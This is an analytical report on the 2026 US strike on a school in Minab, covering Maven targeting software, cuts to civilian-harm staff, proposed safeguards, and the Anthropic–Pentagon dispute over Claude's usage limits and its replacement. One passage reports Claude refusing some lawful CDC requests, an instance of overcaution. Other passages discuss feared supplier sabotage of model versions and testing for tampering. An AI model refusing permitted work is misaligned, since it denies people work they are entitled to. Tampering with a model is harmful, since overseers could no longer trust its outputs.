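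Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information. GAO had found a milder failure to share lessons in AI purchases.

### Maven's part and Palantir's reply

On the available evidence, Maven did not invent the false target. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. If so, automation bias led them into an error of omission.

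Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may be true under the contract for the Maven Smart System, whose terms are not public. Nothing shows that the Pentagon had asked for a tool that checks the age of intelligence, and software that works as specified is not defective, even if its users believe it does more.

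The second claim is harder to assess without Maven's logs. They could show whether Maven displayed the date of the imagery, whether it passed on the platform's warnings, and what the staff clicked on. They might also show whether any other model processed the record, including Anthropic's Claude, which was used with Maven to identify points of interest. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published such logs.

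After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The change suggests that such a check was feasible, though it is not necessarily an admission of fault. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom get AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm because they seldom ask for them.

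CNN's account suggests that people made the final decision, since it describes senior commanders approving strikes despite the warnings. Responsibility under the law of war therefore lies with people and the state they serve. But an officer's signature shows only that someone approved the target file, not how much the software influenced the decision. An officer who sees a tidy file with no flag on it has less reason to ask for a new photograph.

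### The cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon used to have more specialists in civilian harm. Under a plan adopted in 2022, they were to help commanders understand who lived and worked around a target, identify places such as schools and hospitals, and challenge assumptions that could lead planners to mistake a civilian site for a military one. They were also to help investigate deaths and pass on the lessons. They advised commanders but could not veto a strike.

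On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon dismantled most of these units. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report, it cut about 90% of the staff, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

A rough calculation shows how the cut affected the time needed to check a list of 1,000 targets. If a specialist needed half an hour to compare each target with a recent satellite image and a public map, the whole list would take 500 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day could finish in just over six days, while one person would need more than 12 working weeks. The administration spent weeks planning the war, according to the senators' letter, so the old team could probably have checked the first day's list in time, but one person could not have.

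The old team might still have missed the school. Other analysts had reviewed the site without correcting the record, and US strikes killed civilians even when the units had more staff. Lewis said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". A specialist assigned to look for civilians would at least have examined the image for a different purpose than an analyst confirming a naval base.

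### Would the proposed safeguards have caught the error?

The table shows whether each of four safeguards would have addressed each reported failure: a check on the age of the data, a logged review, a written disclosure of what the software cannot detect, and a slower approval. The answers assume that the press accounts are right.

| Reported failure | Data-age check | Logged review | Failure-mode disclosure | Slower approval |
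|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record still showed a military building | Yes, if it made someone look at a recent image | Unlikely, since earlier reviews missed the change | No | Only if reviewers sought new evidence |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Probably, by forcing a new look | Yes, if the log was in that database | Perhaps, if staff learned that the tools were not connected | Unlikely |
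| Commanders bypassed warnings | Only if a warning blocked approval | Perhaps, if a named officer had to give a reason | No, because they had already received the warnings | Probably, if haste was the reason |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Yes, if Maven included one | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | No | Yes, if a missing review blocked approval | No | Only with enough specialists |

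A data-age check looks like the most useful of the four, but it would have needed to remove the target from the list until someone had looked at the building again. The Pentagon already had warnings about old intelligence, and commanders went ahead anyway. The check would also have needed to measure the age of the evidence, because if it measured only the time since the last review, each revalidation of the site would have made an old mistake look current.

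A slower approval would have saved the school only if somebody had used the extra time to check the warnings or get a new image. Analysts had reviewed the site repeatedly in the years before the war, when nobody needed 1,000 targets in a day, and still left it in the database. Waiting would probably have been only a small military disadvantage, because a building does not move. If Central Command feared missiles from the base, it could have struck the rest of the base on the first day and left out the one building in doubt.

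Logging would mainly have made it possible to identify who bypassed the warnings and why. It could also have prevented the strike if officers were less willing to write "expediency" beside their names than to click past an alert. Failure-mode disclosure addresses a narrower problem, the staff's false expectation that Maven checked the age of its sources. A plain statement that it did not would have corrected that expectation, but the senior commanders had already been warned about the weakness.

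The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. Such a comparison might well have found the school, and it would take far less time than 500 hours of human work. But it would miss places that public maps omit, and staff might treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target was safe to strike, a mistake they seem to have made with Maven.

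The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch notes in *Iran* (2026). This duty applied whatever software US forces used, but it sets no maximum age for images and no minimum time for review. The alerts suggest that the Pentagon also had an internal standard for re-vetting old intelligence. No public rule required an unanswered alert to block a strike, or required commanders to record why they had bypassed it.

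The American rules on AI added little. Directive 3000.09 does not require a senior review for Maven or for a missile sent to a location that a person has chosen, and the 2020 "traceable" principle creates no explicit duty to log each strike. No public rule required Palantir to disclose what Maven could not detect.

The Biden administration's framework for AI in national security was still in force on the day of the strike. President Trump repealed it in June 2026. For high-impact uses of AI, the framework required agencies to train operators and guard against over-reliance on the technology. The Pentagon has not said whether it counted Maven's targeting work as high-impact or waived the requirements. Maven still lacked formalised training at the time of the strike.

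### Congress, the UN mission and accountability

In March, six Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the strike. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress also asked Hegseth what part AI was playing in choosing targets. In July the 25 senators gave Hegseth and Cooper a week to provide the full investigation, a public version of it, a briefing and a plan to prevent similar errors. Kaine asked seven questions, including what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and requested answers by 14 August. No public reply to either letter has appeared.

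In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings, and it does not appear to have done so by early December. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their committee chairs could then subpoena the report.

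The main official inquiry to publish its conclusions is the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. On 17 September it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, and found that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity in suppressing protests, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

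The mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and wrote that the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. Commanders could have targeted the building intentionally without knowing that it was a school. The finding of an indiscriminate attack is consistent with their having chosen it without doing enough to learn what it was.

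"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot prosecute anyone. It also lacked the US government's account, because Washington did not answer its three letters. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

There is no public record of anyone facing charges, dismissal or military discipline over the strike. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school and Hegseth's earlier move to repeal civilian-protection requirements. Hegseth remains in office. General Jeffrey Kruse lost his job as DIA director over a different matter, after the leak of a DIA assessment that contradicted Trump's claims about the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The DIA had produced that assessment without waiting for a request from Central Command. According to CNN,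 the agency received no request for the same kind of analysis after Minab and had not begun one by early July.

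## The Anthropic dispute and dependence on suppliers

On 27 February 2026, the day before the strike on the school in Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. The Pentagon, which used Claude within Maven, had six months to phase it out, so US forces were still using the model when they went to war. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, but it had not cut off the service. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

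### Four agreements, one model

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic filed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on other companies' platforms. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that Claude sorted and analysed information in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

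A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 CDAO gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling, but in practice the Pentagon depended on one supplier. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, calls it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". An agreement with a second company offers little protection until that company's model has permission to run on classified networks and engineers have connected it to the software troops use.

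Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth then extended that demand to every AI contract in his January strategy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording for three months.

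Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to keep using and essential.

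Amodei refused on 26 February. Trump announced the ban the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that bar.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo from Michael. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

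### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may use force, and nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses, commanders would have to follow different company rules for every tool, and might discover during an operation that the supplier interpreted a rule differently. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception. If that account is right, an attack could be over before anyone answered. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

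The Pentagon also has reason to worry about limits that are not in any contract, because the way a developer trains a model can lead it to refuse a lawful task that the contract permits. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is close to the disclosure of failure modes that responsible AI rules are supposed to encourage. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not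 written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer that has tested its model knows things about the model's errors that a general does not, but the developer has no special authority on whether surveillance law is adequate. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results might not have ended the disagreement.

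The Pentagon's argument is weaker where elected officials have not set a limit. Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon can change, and Congress has not enacted the Senate committee's draft rules on human control. A "lawful" standard therefore leaves many safety decisions to the Pentagon, the organisation that wants to use the weapon.

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. They still disagreed about whether the Pentagon could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

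### The terms competitors accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By May, eight companies, including OpenAI, had accepted lawful-use terms for classified networks.

| Use | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | "All lawful uses" |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
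| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Suggesting targets for an officer to approve | Outside the two prohibitions | Allowed if lawful |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |

The third use matters most for Minab. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over autonomous weapons, but in the process that led to the deaths at the school, software only advised and an officer approved the strike. Anthropic's limits would therefore not have kept Claude out of that targeting process.

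The competitors' agreements may contain other safeguards, but outsiders have seen few of those agreements in full. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". The memo is poor evidence of what the contract contains because it came from an angry rival, but it does point to a real difference in method. A usage policy depends on the customer keeping a promise, while a safety layer is usually software that blocks or flags certain requests. Software can enforce a limit without trusting the customer, but it gives whoever controls it a power over military operations that the Pentagon did not want a company to have.

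### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
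| Main decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that Section 3252 targets covert sabotage by an adversary and does not cover an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

Her findings on procedure bear on who checks compliance, because the Pentagon bypassed the safeguards for this decision. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The law also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth named none in his six letters to congressional committees. Michael's office also runs the Barrier Removal Board and houses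 the official who authorises Maven's software.

The government's technical argument changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude or change it during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and nobody rebutted this. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before handing it over, and wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin answered that many suppliers could do the same.

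The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more latitude. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the loss of trust might justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September the same two formed the majority and held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

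The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and no decision on the rehearing appears to be public. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

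The California designation was also narrower than the danger the government described. The Justice Department told Lin that a contractor could still use Claude to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Yet if a sabotaged model could distort an intelligence summary, it could also put a flaw in that software.

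### Seven months to replace Claude

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October, more than seven months after Trump's order and about five weeks after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

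Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Both men had reason to present the change as a success. Neither supplied test results, and Grok's speed does not show whether its answers are accurate enough for targeting.

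Whether this reliance was fragile depends on how the Pentagon might have lost Claude. Replacing Claude took too long to protect the Pentagon from a sudden withdrawal on the eve of a war. No military function is known to have stopped, but Claude kept running during the phase-out. The Pentagon had working copies that Anthropic could not switch off, and the company did not try to obstruct the replacement.

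Trade associations told the California court that contractors faced terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a lack of clear guidance on which requirements applied to products containing work done with Anthropic's technology. Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted more of that technology. According to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

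### What had to be tested again

Engineers cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so they have to train a new one and replace the old one completely. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, it and the cloud companies test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. Testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, so they are at least independent of the supplier.

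Changing suppliers should take more work than moving from one Claude model to the next. Instructions that worked well for Claude may produce worse answers from ChatGPT. Connections to databases and other tools need checking, and analysts who have learned to spot one model's typical mistakes must learn another's. The Pentagon has not disclosed which of these checks it made before moving Maven.

The removal may also have damaged the evidence about past strikes. An investigator would need the same Claude model and the original prompts and data to repeat an analysis from February 2026. The chief information officer's order covered "all DoW systems and networks", and the Pentagon has not said whether it preserved copies for investigators.

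### More suppliers, less time for each test

Michael's remedy is to use models from several companies, which gives the Pentagon an alternative if one supplier withdraws, falls behind or refuses its terms. But the models still run inside Palantir's software, so adding more models does not reduce the Pentagon's reliance on Maven.

Hegseth's strategy requires open interfaces, which make it easier to swap models. But a replacement can accept the same files and return answers in the same format while making different errors.

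Testing also takes more work as the number of models rises. Suppose the unit in the vehicle detector example uses a language model to summarise reports about suspected launchers. Testers want to show that fewer than 0.5% of summaries contain a serious error, using the same 95% confidence limit as for the detector. Checking 2,000 summaries against the original reports, at six minutes each, takes 200 hours per model.

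| Arrangement | New models a year | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one release a year | 1 | 200 |
| One supplier, a release every two months | 6 | 1,200 |
| Three suppliers, each with a release every two months | 18 | 3,600 |

If the unit has only 1,200 hours a year, each of the 18 models gets about 67 hours, enough for 667 summaries. With so few, a model can pass only if it makes no serious errors. Even a good model, with a true error rate of 0.2%, would pass only about one time in four. The unit would have to reject most good models, relax its threshold or skip some releases.

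Skipping releases is sensible for a system that helps to choose targets. The unit could keep a tested model in service and a tested spare from another company, and replace either one only when a new model offered a clear advantage. Hegseth's target of using new models within 30 days of their release instead pushes buyers to adopt them quickly. It also weakens the main defence against the sabotage that government lawyers described, which is the Pentagon's testing for tampered versions before deployment. Software could do some of this testing, but someone would have to test that software too.

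Evidence in the California case suggests that Claude Gov already came close to meeting NSPM-11's requirement that no company be able to disable or alter a vital system without approval. The requirement would be more useful for models that run on a supplier's own computers. It cannot make a company sell its next model, and it offers no protection when the government itself bans the supplier. A notice period like the one Cooke recommends for British contracts would not protect against such a ban either, because in this case the customer ended the relationship.

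### What a supplier can know about its model's use

In June 2026 Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, The Next Web reported. The evidence in court makes his answer plausible. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov records for each one. The company therefore had no way of finding out whether the Pentagon respected its two prohibitions.

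Anthropic could ask how its models perform in combat, but asking proved risky. In his memo, Michael called Anthropic a threat partly because its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later explained that this referred to a comment an Anthropic executive had made to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use in question, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how their models perform in combat.

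This limits what failure-mode disclosure can achieve. A developer can describe the errors it finds in its own tests, but it cannot warn other users about a mistake in a classified targeting system unless someone tells it. The Pentagon could report such mistakes to suppliers without the place or target, giving only the model version, the type of task and the error. It could also give the full record to a cleared investigator outside the programme. For Minab, the investigator could start with the prompts and risk scores, if the Pentagon kept them.
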